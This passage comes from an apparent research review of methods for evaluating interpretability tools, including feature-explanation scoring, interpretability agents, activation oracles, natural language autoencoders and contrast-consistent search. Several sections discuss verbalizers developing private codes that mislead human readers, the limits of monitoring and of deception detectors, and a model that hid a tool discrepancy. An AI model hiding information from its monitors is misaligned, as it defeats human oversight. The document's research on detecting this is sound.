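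Labels made without reference to the features can provide a better test of them. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared features of image models with the concepts that datasets list for each image. Its scores dropped sharply for untrained autoencoders and random activations, but few text datasets include the concept lists this method needs.

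The scores also depend on how researchers run the test. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) found that the choice of texts, examples, explainer and wording together caused more variation than the design of the autoencoder. On Pythia-160M, the random choice of examples alone accounted for 59% of the variation in simulation scores, and the autoencoder's design for less than 7%. For most of the tests, the ten best features from two different draws of examples overlapped about as much as expected by chance. Fuzzing was unreliable even when only the wording of the explanation changed. Averages were much more stable, so Heap and colleagues' comparison, which pools 100 features per autoencoder, should be more reliable than a claim about any one feature.

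### Passing the test without the explanation

A scorer might also do well because of how researchers built the test. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public site for exploring features. Passages that activated a GPT-2 feature had 1.9 marked words on average, while the others had 3.6, because the software marked the two kinds of passage by different rules. A method that only counted the marks was 96.9% accurate, averaged over the two kinds, compared with 83.8% for language models given the explanation. This method required the number of marks in the non-activating passages as an input. A version without that input was still 90.2% accurate on new features, where the language models were 84.4% accurate.

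There is little sign that the language models used this shortcut, although they could have. When Chen gave both kinds of passage the same pattern of marks, the score of one model, a Llama, changed by only 0.001. Chen also did not show that published rankings of features are wrong. His results mean that a score of 84% is weak evidence for an explanation if a rule that ignores the explanation can score higher. He therefore recommends reporting the best such rule next to every score, much like a text-only baseline.

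Another useful control is to swap in the wrong explanations. On ordinary passages cut at random points, a commercial model's predictions had a correlation of 0.33 with the recorded activations when it was given the right explanation and 0.01 when it was given one for a different feature, so the right explanation improved its predictions on these passages.

### Grading an agent against published research

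Some AI agents now carry out whole analyses. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built one from Claude Opus 4.1 to explain circuits that people had already found (*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*). Most of the components were attention heads, parts of a network that copy information between word positions. The agent ran experiments on each component, described its role and grouped components with similar roles. A judge, GPT-5, then matched the agent's descriptions to those in six published analyses.

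The agent agreed fairly well with the published work, but no better than a system that received a fixed set of experimental results and answered in one step. Haklay and colleagues also found reasons to distrust the comparison with published work. One of the six tasks was the well-known Mary and John task, in which GPT-2 Small has to name the recipient. When they asked Claude about the circuit for this task without giving it any data, it listed individual heads and their roles from memory, though it had not mentioned recognizing the task during the analysis. In other tasks, it could guess roles that resembled the published ones.

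One test of how much the agent relied on memory mixed its experimental results with scrambled ones. The agent's accuracy dropped sharply once more than 70% of the mixture was scrambled, so it must have used the data. When less was scrambled, accuracy hardly changed, either because the real pattern was still visible or because the agent filled in the gaps from memory.

The published answers were also open to dispute. Earlier researchers had called one head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. In a test on 150 ordinary texts, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. An agent that rejected the label would lose points even though its description may be better.

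As an alternative, Haklay and colleagues propose a measure that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly affect the model's predictions. For each pair, they separately swapped the weights that determine where a head looks (KQ) and those that determine what it copies (OV). The distance between the heads is

$$d(h_1, h_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{KQ}} + \sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{OV}}\right),$$

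where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much a swap changes the probabilities of the next token. A good grouping puts heads close to others in their own group and far from the rest. The silhouette score expresses this as $(b - a)/\max(a, b)$, where $a$ is a head's average distance to its own group and $b$ its average distance to the nearest other group.

| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, average | One-step system, average |
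|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient's name, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Recipient's name, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Colours of objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The published groups always score higher than random ones, which suggests that the measure detects something real. However, it scores only the grouping, so an agent could group the heads correctly and describe every group wrongly without lowering its score. Two heads that barely affect the output would also look similar, even if they do different things.

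### Choosing a check on the annotator

A second annotator helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. If two annotators are each wrong on 10% of stories independently, both are wrong on only 1%, and most errors show up as disagreements. If all their errors come from misreading "it" in the same way, both are wrong on the same 10% and they never disagree. In *C²R* (2026), feature scores from GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 had correlations of 0.81 to 0.94. But the two models come from the same developer and may share mistakes, so their agreement is limited evidence that the scores are right. People and models probably share fewer mistakes. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) used disagreements between language models and paid crowd workers to find errors in the workers' labels, and the models were more often right when they were more confident.

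Human spot checks work where a person can establish the answer. A random sample of 50 labels from the key stories would contain about five errors, perhaps enough for someone to notice that they all involve "it". Checking the stories on which two probes disagree is more efficient. Here, those are the 100 stories that the annotator got wrong, and checking a few of them would identify the better probe. For small datasets, people can check every label, as *Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?* (2026) did with 5,088 words that ChatGPT had labelled.

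Executable checks are the most convincing where a real environment exists, because they don't rely on another reader's judgement. But checks that test only whether a description runs will miss most of the errors that Djaffal and colleagues found.

For some properties, none of these checks is available. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. A language model would readily label transcripts this way, and a second might agree, but a person checking the labels would have to guess from the same text what the model that wrote it intended.

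## Translating activations into sentences

An annotator that labels a transcript sees only the text. A verbalizer is a language model that describes another model's activations in sentences, so it could in principle report things the text doesn't reveal, such as the model's representation of where the key is. The two kinds used in the earlier experiments differ mainly in their training. Activation oracles learn from questions whose answers researchers already know, while natural language autoencoders learn to write descriptions from which a second network can rebuild the activation. Both write fluent descriptions even when the descriptions are wrong.

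### Answering questions about an activation

The simplest method, Patchscopes, needs no training. Researchers run the target model (the one they want to interpret) on a text and copy one of its activations. They then insert it into another run, often of the same model, on a prompt such as "The name of the city is", and read the completion.

LatentQA trains a model, called the verbalizer, to answer questions about activations. Its training examples are conversations in which a chatbot is given a hidden instruction, such as to talk like a pirate. The verbalizer receives activations from the conversation, along with a question such as "What is the assistant's tone?", and learns to give the answer that follows from the instruction.

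Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained verbalizers on a broader mixture of about a million examples. They used three kinds of task:

- questions about hidden instructions, taken from LatentQA
- yes-or-no questions from existing datasets, such as whether a film review is positive
- predicting up to 20 tokens that come just before or after the activations in the original text

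The last task needs no labels because the text supplies the answer. To give the oracle an activation $v$, the researchers put a placeholder in its prompt and add $v$ to the oracle's own activation $h$ at that position, after an early layer:

$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \, \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The bars stand for the length of a vector, so the oracle receives the direction of $v$ but not its length.

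Users can ask an oracle anything, including questions unlike those in its training, but the question itself may suggest an answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple rewordings of a question shifted the scores by up to 10%. In one test, they asked why a model had answered a question about bypassing electronic locks as it did, and the oracle invented a story about users choosing a brand name because it was easy to remember. Their narrow training data probably made this worse. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists hallucination and vagueness among the problems of current oracles. It proposes better conversational data, activations from several layers and positions, and a stronger injected signal.

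### Rebuilding the activation from a description

Oracles can learn only from cases where researchers know the answer. Natural language autoencoders avoid this restriction by using the activation itself as the target. In the key story, the verbalizer would receive the activation at the last full stop and write a few short passages, perhaps including "a household object has just moved to a bag". The reconstructor, a second language model, receives only these passages and outputs a vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train the two together to minimize the squared distance between this vector and the original activation:

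$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim V(h)}\left[\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2\right]$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $z$ is a description sampled from the verbalizer $V$, and $R$ is the reconstructor. To turn the loss into a score, they compare it with $\mathcal{L}_0$, the loss of a reconstructor that always outputs the average activation. They call the score the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

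$$\text{FVE} = \frac{\mathcal{L}_0 - \mathcal{L}}{\mathcal{L}_0}$$

Always outputting the average therefore scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1.

This loss does not require the description to be true or even readable. When both networks started as copies of the target model, the verbalizer produced nonsense. The researchers therefore begin with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and lists the features that a language model would probably use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to write these lists from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to recover the activations from the lists. The warm start typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

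In the main stage, the verbalizer writes descriptions, and training reinforces those that lead to a close reconstruction. A penalty keeps its wording near that of the warm start. The finished autoencoders for three Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. In some early runs without a warm start, the descriptions became garbled while the FVE rose, so a rising FVE doesn't guarantee meaningful sentences. The warm start keeps the descriptions readable, but it also teaches the verbalizer to write what Claude imagined a model would be thinking. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that this introduces unknown biases.

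### From rabbit to mouse

If a description is about something the model uses, changing the description should make it possible to change what the model does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this on a rhyme. When given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 usually ended the next line with "rabbit". The verbalizer's description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model was planning the rhyme.

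1. The researchers edited the description, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese".
2. They ran the original and the edited description through the reconstructor and subtracted one resulting vector from the other.
3. They added this difference, scaled to a chosen strength, to the model's activation at the line break and let the model finish the couplet.

When the edit was strong enough, the model no longer wrote "rabbit", and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house". But the edit succeeded only about half the time, and some lines were garbled, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The plan may be spread over several positions, or depend more on another layer.

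The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the added vector might simply have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoided this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but a line in the model's instructions indicated that even numbers earned a reward, and the model almost always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of the activation at the end of that line. The resulting vector made odd answers more common and worked better than a random vector. The edit didn't mention a particular number or a switch to odd ones, so this is better evidence that the description had captured something the model's choice depended on. However, the behaviour was fragile and apparently didn't occur in the public version of the model.

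### Could the text alone have given the answer?

A verbalizer may also succeed without revealing anything about the target model. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues asked whether verbalizers convey information available only from a model's internals. In their task, taken from earlier evaluations of these methods, the target model reads a text that mentions, for example, the United States, and the verbalizer has to name the country's currency from the activations. The text-only baseline was the same language model, given only the text and the question. The table gives the average accuracy over six kinds of fact.

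| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only baseline | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Verbalizer trained on LatentQA | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |

Patchscopes scored lowest, even though the researchers inserted the activation at every layer in turn and counted a success if any output contained the answer. With Llama, the trained verbalizer beat the baseline on athletes' sports and positions but did worse on foods' countries of origin.

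These results show that the task can't establish whether a verbalizer reads anything beyond the text, though it may still do so. To test whether it could be relying on the text, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from the activations, then had an ordinary language model answer the questions from the reconstruction. With activations from every position, this model's accuracy also averaged about 0.64, so the activations contain enough of the text to explain the trained verbalizer's score. With a single activation, the reconstruction accounted for only some of Patchscopes' correct answers.

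The answer may also come from the verbalizer's own knowledge. When the verbalizer had learned facts that the target hadn't, it often supplied the answer itself. In the key story, a verbalizer that associates keys with bags might write "bag" even if the target represents the key as in the drawer.

A better test needs answers that the verbalizer can't get from the text or from its own knowledge. PersonaQA, also from Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, uses invented people. The target model learns from their biographies that, for example, Maria Silva's favourite food is pizza. It then reads only "My name is Maria Silva", and the verbalizer has to name her favourite food from the activations. In the original experiment, verbalizers trained on LatentQA did not do significantly better than chance.

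Karvonen and colleagues built their own version with 100 invented people and got somewhat better results. They trained their oracles to read the original model, before it learned the biographies, so the oracles couldn't have learned the answers in training. On models with public weights, accuracy rose from about 5% for an untrained oracle to about 14% with the full training mixture. On Claude Haiku 3.5 it reached 35%, though the training mixture made no clear difference. Most answers were still wrong, but the correct ones are hard to explain without information from the activations. The highest achievable score is also unclear, because the target models may not have stored the facts very robustly. They answered more than 80% of open questions about these people correctly, but did little better than chance when the same facts appeared in yes-or-no questions.

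Another way to rule out text reconstruction is to test activations that no text produced. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) combined activations as in the analogy "king minus man plus woman". The descriptions mostly named the word that completes the analogy and rarely the subtracted word. They also applied autoencoders to the difference between the activations of a model with a planted secret word and those of the original model, and recovered the word in most cases.

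Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B to judge the age group of a blog's author, the period in which a book was written, and the native language of an essay's writer. For almost all of 32 ways of asking, Qwen was more accurate when given an autoencoder's descriptions of its own activations than when given the document. Its activations evidently contained information about the writers that it didn't report when asked directly. But Claude Opus 4.8, given only the text, was much more accurate than Qwen with either input. Whether a verbalizer provides any uplift therefore depends on the capability of the model used for the text-only baseline.

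### What false claims look like

Descriptions from natural language autoencoders often contain confabulations, confident statements that are false or have no basis in the activation. To study them, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract each description's claims about the input text and check them against the text. For a passage on Korean history, a description might correctly identify the subject as records of the Joseon dynasty but name a historical source that the passage doesn't mention. General claims, like the one about the subject, were right more often than specific ones, like the one about the source. Most false claims were still related to the text.

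They also compared descriptions at the last ten positions of each text. Claims that appeared at several positions were more likely to be true, so the researchers look for recurring themes and put little weight on a detail that appears once. However, recurrence is not independent confirmation, because the same verbalizer writes every description. If it tends to associate keys with bags, it may make the same mistake at all ten positions.

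The share of false claims stayed roughly constant during training, while reconstruction improved. On average, removing a true claim from a description harmed the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual false claims.

The researchers also tested whether the verbalizer was hiding information for the reconstructor in the descriptions, for example in their word order. They paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. Each change lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. Compressing the descriptions to two or three sentences lowered it much more, but this also removes content. These results make a code based on style or order unlikely. The tests are less likely to detect a code in which a wrong word regularly stands for something else, because a good paraphrase keeps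 the wrong meaning.

The fact-checking covered only claims about the input text. Nobody could check claims about what the model was thinking in the same way, and their error rate may well be different.

### Good reconstruction with little grounding

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, measured how much the reconstruction depends on each claim. He first rescaled the similarity between the original and rebuilt activations so that 0 is what a description of an unrelated activation would get and 1 is perfect. He then changed one claim $c$ in a description $z$ to a false alternative and left everything else alone. The grounding of the claim is the resulting drop in the score $\tilde{r}$:

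$$\Delta \tilde{r}(c) = \tilde{r}(z) - \tilde{r}(z_{\neg c})$$

Here $z_{\neg c}$ is the description with the claim changed. The claim counts as grounded if the change lowers the score by more than a threshold. Suppose a description that includes "the key is in the bag" scores 0.84, and changing "bag" to "drawer" lowers the score to 0.83. The drop of 0.01 is below the lowest threshold Dingeto used, so the claim doesn't count as grounded, whether or not it is true.

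On web text, descriptions from a publicly released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.84 on average. Of 1,517 specific claims, only about 2% were grounded at the middle threshold (4.2% at the lowest and 1.6% at the highest). Reconstruction still worked after paraphrasing but failed when Dingeto masked the content words, which suggests it depends on the general topic.

The 2% is a lower bound, because in a control the method detected a topic known to be encoded in the activation only 28% of the time. Many of the specific facts may also be missing from the activation, since probes recovered them about a third as accurately as they recovered the general topic. Part of the problem is therefore that the verbalizer adds details that the activation doesn't contain.

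Dingeto found another problem in small synthetic worlds, where he generated the text from a template and so knew every fact in it. The verbalizers first learned from correct descriptions, but they developed private codes in all five runs of standard training. For example, a verbalizer might write "flowerpot" whenever the key is in the drawer. If the reconstructor learns that "flowerpot" means the drawer, it can rebuild the activation perfectly, but anyone else who reads the sentence will think the key is in the flowerpot.

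Such a claim is grounded but false, so Dingeto looked for facts where the share of grounded claims was much higher than the share of true ones, and found gaps of 30 to 80 percentage points. He then replaced the reconstructor with an independent one that had never seen the verbalizer's output. For the coded facts, the share of grounded claims fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims remained grounded, so the new reconstructor wasn't simply worse at its task.

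These were toy networks with rigid templates, and autoencoders built from large language models may be less likely to invent codes. To remove the codes, Dingeto trained the target model so that chosen facts stay easy to read from its activations. This worked in the synthetic worlds, but in a small pretrained language model the descriptions conveyed the chosen facts only partly. The method also doesn't help someone who has to audit a model without retraining it.

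Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proved that no reconstruction score can rule out private codes. Let $\sigma$ be any reversible relabelling of texts, such as one that exchanges "drawer" and "bag". Suppose the verbalizer's output goes through $\sigma$, and the reconstructor reverses this before it starts. Then

$$(R \circ \sigma^{-1}) \circ (\sigma \circ V) = R \circ V.$$

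The two relabellings cancel, so every reconstruction stays the same, but a person now reads "drawer" where the original verbalizer wrote "bag". The proof doesn't rule out that good reconstruction and truthful descriptions usually go together in the autoencoders that training produces. But Denamganaï cites an experiment by Zhang and Turner, who started an autoencoder from implausible descriptions. That autoencoder reached an FVE of 0.68, against 0.70 for the standard version, but made only about a tenth as many plausible claims.

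Denamganaï also tested released autoencoders for private codes by giving descriptions written for one model family to another family's reconstructor. For Qwen's autoencoder, the outside reconstructor did as well as its own. Gemma's own reconstructor did better in some tests, so Gemma's descriptions may use some conventions that outside reconstructors don't share.

### Choosing between a true and a false account

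Private codes are therefore not the main reason these descriptions can be hard to use. Denamganaï directly tested how useful the descriptions are, using 96 real chatbot conversations for Qwen and 93 for Gemma. For each conversation, a language model wrote short, true accounts, then edited each into up to eight false ones by changing one or two details. For example, it might change a request about trademark rules to one about copyright rules. A judge, also a language model, had to pick the true account after reading an autoencoder's description of one activation near the end of the conversation.

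Since the wording alone can reveal which account is the original, he also ran the judge with a description from a different conversation. The result is a floor, and the gain is the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{floor}}{1 - \text{floor}}$$

Qwen's descriptions scored 0.615 against a floor of 0.56, a gain of 12%. The gain for Gemma's descriptions was about 25%. The same judge gained 92% to 100% when it read the conversation instead. Using an activation oracle's answers in place of the descriptions gave a gain of 19%, still far below the gain from reading the conversation. Qwen's descriptions identify the conversation fairly well, but not the details. When the false accounts came from other conversations, the gain rose to between 58% and 74%, depending on how the test used the descriptions.

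The test is somewhat demanding, because a description of one activation can't mention every detail of a conversation. The oracle also received only the request "Describe this text" and had to read a layer it had not been trained on. A second experiment, which used the hint setting, provides stronger evidence. A linear probe could detect from the activation whether the hint had caused the model's answer, but the autoencoders' descriptions never mentioned the hint.

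### When more training makes descriptions less useful

Longer training doesn't necessarily help. Bazzani and Mossing repeatedly tested autoencoders for Qwen3-8B over 500 training steps. Besides asking the questions about writers, they checked whether a description revealed a planted secret word, whether it named a plausible method for a maths problem the model solved without writing down any steps, and whether it showed that a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer.

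Every score improved greatly in the first 100 steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the scores for maths methods and the period of a book fell. The scores for hints and the age of blog authors stayed about the same, while detection of secret words continued to improve for most of training.

Bazzani and Mossing suggest that some information may not be in the activations. This could explain the flat score for hints and would fit the earlier CHIVE experiments, in which verbalizers didn't help an agent predict the effect of edits to a prompt. Denamganaï's probe is evidence against this as a general explanation, although he used different models and hints.

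Other information may be present but contribute little to reconstruction. A description has limited space, and quoting the text may improve reconstruction more than naming the maths method, so training gradually replaces the method with quotations. This would explain why some scores rose and then fell. In the remaining cases, such as the secret words, the verbalizer may need more training.

They also tried to reduce confabulation directly by training for 50 more steps with a reward for true claims and a penalty for false ones, as judged by a language model. The descriptions became substantially more accurate about the text, with no clear loss on most other tests. When the researchers applied the same reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and heavily hedged. The 50 extra steps are a practical improvement, but the reward can only use claims that someone can check. A verbalizer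 might become more accurate about what the text contains without becoming more accurate about what the model is thinking. Readers who saw few errors in the checkable claims would then trust the rest too much.

### How much confidence to put in an oracle's answer

A wrong answer does less damage if the oracle also signals low confidence. Karvonen and colleagues did not train their oracles to express uncertainty, and the oracles often gave wrong answers confidently. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compares five ways to estimate how likely an answer is to be right. It uses four oracles and target models that each have one of 20 secret words planted in them. Neither the target's prompt nor its answer contains the word, so an oracle that merely reconstructs the text will be wrong.

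The table shows how well each kind of confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, measured by AUROC.

| Source of the confidence | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of each of the 20 candidate words | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Probability of the word the oracle wrote | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
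| Probability of the label "very high" when asked for its confidence | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| A number from 0 to 100 that the oracle wrote | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

The confidence scores the oracles wrote were no help in judging whether their answers were correct. The Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote "100" almost every time, although only 22% of its answers were correct, and the Qwen3.6-27B oracle gave higher scores on average when it was wrong than when it was right.

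Comparing the candidate words also raised accuracy, from 22–43% with free answers to 53–65%. Most of the wrong free answers were words outside the candidate list, such as "secret" or "password", and were often copied from the question. In a third to half of these cases, the secret word still had the highest probability among the candidates, so the oracle had extracted more information than its answer showed.

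When an auditor is looking for an unknown secret and has no list of candidates, Torrielli and colleagues recommend sampling 20 answers and checking the ones with the most agreement first. An auditor who has five secrets with known answers can also adjust the randomness of the sampling so that 80% agreement means roughly an 80% chance of being right. This adjustment may not carry over to questions about the model's motives, which have no known answers to calibrate against.

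### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that reconstruction is the wrong kind of test for an explanation. For example, a verbalizer might write that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough for the reconstructor to produce the right vector. The second part is a claim about what the activation does, and deleting it or replacing it with a false claim might not make the reconstruction any worse. Even when such a claim does affect the reconstruction, it is scored on whether it moves the vector closer to the original, regardless of whether it is true.

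They contrast this with an experiment in which researchers asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers had concluded that the model first represents Texas and then answers "Austin". They predicted that replacing the feature for Texas with one for California would change the answer to "Sacramento", and it did. The prediction would probably have failed if the explanation had been wrong. A reconstruction score doesn't test any prediction about the model's behaviour.

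Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use descriptions to form hypotheses and then test them by other means, since they don't treat reconstruction as proof either. In one case, they asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool they had rigged to return 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on that result. A separate method that traces which features contribute to an answer supported this account.

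In another case, an early version of the model sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian before anything in the message suggested it. The researchers suspected faulty training examples and found some in which somebody had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. An oracle would have been less useful because nobody would have known to ask it about Russian.

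In both cases, the evidence came from the later check, so a description with many wrong details would still have been useful. Šekrst and Geld accept this use, but object that no such check is available where it matters most. Researchers can look for faulty training data, but they have no record to compare with a description of a hidden objective or strategic deception in a deployed model, so even a plausible description remains a hypothesis. Measurements of whether a model suspects that it is being tested have the same problem.

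Šekrst and Geld propose separating the part of a description that identifies an activation from the part about what the activation does, and testing the second part by editing it. If the edit doesn't change the reconstructed vector, the score doesn't support that claim, and the auditor should mark it as unverified. If the vector does change, researchers can add the difference to the model's activation, as in the rabbit experiment, and see whether the behaviour changes as the claim predicts. This would let researchers test some claims about a model's reasons without knowing its true state. But a failed test would be hard to interpret, since even the change from "rabbit" to "mouse" worked only about half the time.

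## Consistency checks in place of labels

Rebuilding an activation tests a description only against the activation it came from. Researchers can also test a model's answers against each other, because true statements can't contradict one another. For example, a key can't be in both the bag and the drawer, so a model that answers "yes" to both "Is the key in the bag?" and "Is the key in the drawer?" has made at least one mistake. Researchers can detect this without knowing where the key is.

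Some researchers use consistency rules to catch mistakes in answers that nobody can check one by one. Others use them to train probes or produce labels, which is more ambitious because it assumes that whatever satisfies the rules is what the model represents as true.

### A probe trained on contradictions

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a probe for truth without telling it which statements are true:

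1. The researchers turn each yes-or-no question into two texts, $x^+$, which ends with the answer "Yes", and $x^-$, which ends with "No".
2. They run both texts through the model and record the activations.
3. They subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". Otherwise, the probe might detect only the last word.
4. They train a linear probe to give each text a probability $p$ of being true, by minimizing a loss that needs no labels.

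For one question, the loss is

$$L = \left[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\right]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2.$$

The left-hand term measures consistency and is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by always returning 0.5, so the right-hand term rewards confidence. It is small only if the probe gives one of the two texts a low probability.

Suppose the question is whether the key is in the bag, and the probe returns 0.9 for the "Yes" text and 0.2 for the "No" text. The consistency term is $(0.9 - 0.8)^2 = 0.01$ and the confidence term is $0.2^2 = 0.04$, for a loss of 0.05. To get one answer, Burns and colleagues average $p(x^+)$ and $1 - p(x^-)$, which here gives 0.85, or "yes".

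Swapping the two probabilities doesn't change the loss, so CCS sorts answers into two groups without determining which group is true. Burns and colleagues chose whichever interpretation was more accurate on the test questions, which requires labels. They also describe a way to choose without labels, using statements joined by "and".

Across ten datasets and five models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. Asking the models directly, with a correction for their bias towards certain answers, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on correct labels gave 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model stayed above 80%. The model may encode correct answers that it doesn't output, but the prefix may only have been unfamiliar, since correctly answered questions at the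 start had a similar effect.

Another result raised doubts about whether the consistency rule mattered. When the researchers dropped the loss and instead took the direction along which the paired activations differed most, they got 70.1%.

### What Alice thinks

Suppose the story about the key also contains the sentence "Alice thinks the key is in the drawer", and Alice is wrong. One probe might read where the key is, and another whether Alice would agree with the answer. The table shows what four possible probes return for the question "Is the key in the bag?"

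| Probe | $p$ for "Yes" | $p$ for "No" | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads where the key is | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Reads whether Alice agrees | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Always undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Accepts everything | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

The loss rules out the probes in the last two rows, but it can't distinguish the truth from Alice's opinion. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that the loss can't distinguish between any features that divide the questions into two groups. Let $h(q)$ be 1 for questions in one group and 0 for the rest. A probe with $p(x^+) = h(q)$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h(q)$ has a loss of zero, whether $h$ stands for the truth, Alice's opinion or the presence of the word "banana".

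The proof shows only that such probes exist, not that training finds them, so Farquhar and colleagues tested whether probes on the language model Chinchilla-70B could tell positive film reviews from negative ones. CCS did well on the plain reviews. When the researchers added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, accuracy fell to chance, and many of the probes told the two words apart perfectly. When they added Alice's opinion instead, the probes predicted her opinion and not the tone of the review. Two other methods that need no labels failed in the same way.

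In a subtler test, Alice identified the topics of texts. Worked examples showed that she always gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism, but the test did not include her opinion about the question at hand. On texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes predicted the answer Alice would give, although they differed from the others only in their random starting values. The other two methods still mostly predicted the right topic.

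Farquhar and colleagues conclude that these methods find the most prominent feature in the activations. They concede that their probes may not have detected Alice's opinion itself. The prompt contained "positive" or "negative" once in her opinion and once in the proposed answer, so a probe that only detects whether the two words match would have given the same results. This explanation doesn't require the model to represent what Alice thinks, but it does little to defend CCS, because the probe would still not be detecting whether the answer is true.

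Further consistency rules might exclude a random word such as "banana", which has no logical relations to anything else. They are much less likely to exclude a person's opinions, which are mostly consistent, and representing the opinions of many groups and individuals would help a model predict text from the internet. The human simulator, which reports what an observer would conclude, poses the same problem.

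It also isn't always clear what a consistent probe should return. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested how probes respond to earlier sentences. The probability a probe assigns to "The children are wet" should rise after a sentence about four children playing in water, and should not change after a string of random characters. The probes generally responded to relevant sentences, but often to irrelevant ones too. The correct response is less clear when the prompt labels the sentence about the water incorrect. A model could accept that label, or it could rely on its own estimate of whether the children are in the water. Schouten and colleagues score probes against both standards, and no probe can meet both perfectly.

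### Labels that predict each other

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes internal coherence maximization (ICM), which produces labels for a whole dataset instead of a probe. It searches for labels that don't contradict each other and that the model can predict from one another. The version for large datasets works in rounds:

1. The pretrained model labels every question. Where labels conflict, the algorithm switches to the most probable labels that don't.
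2. It divides the questions at random into several parts, but keeps questions together if the answer to one limits the answer to another.
3. For each part, it trains the model on the labels of all the other parts and has the trained model label this part again. It then removes any new contradictions.
4. It merges the new labels, trains the model on them and starts the next round.

With the key stories, "the key is in the bag" and "the key is in the drawer" would stay in the same part, so the model would have to label them using what it had learned from other stories. This should remove mistakes that are few and follow no pattern, because the other labels don't support them.

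*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) notes that ICM and related methods have matched training on correct labels, and offers a theory of why. Many sets of labels are free of contradictions, and these methods choose among them by the probability the pretrained model assigns to the whole set. They succeed if the model's probabilities are close to those of the process that generates the correct labels. The supervision therefore comes from the pretraining text. If that text contains a widespread misconception, labels that repeat it may well be the most coherent ones. A dataset in which Alice comments on every question would cause a similar problem, since labels that record whether Alice agrees are also easy to predict from one question to the next.

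### Stress tests with harder data

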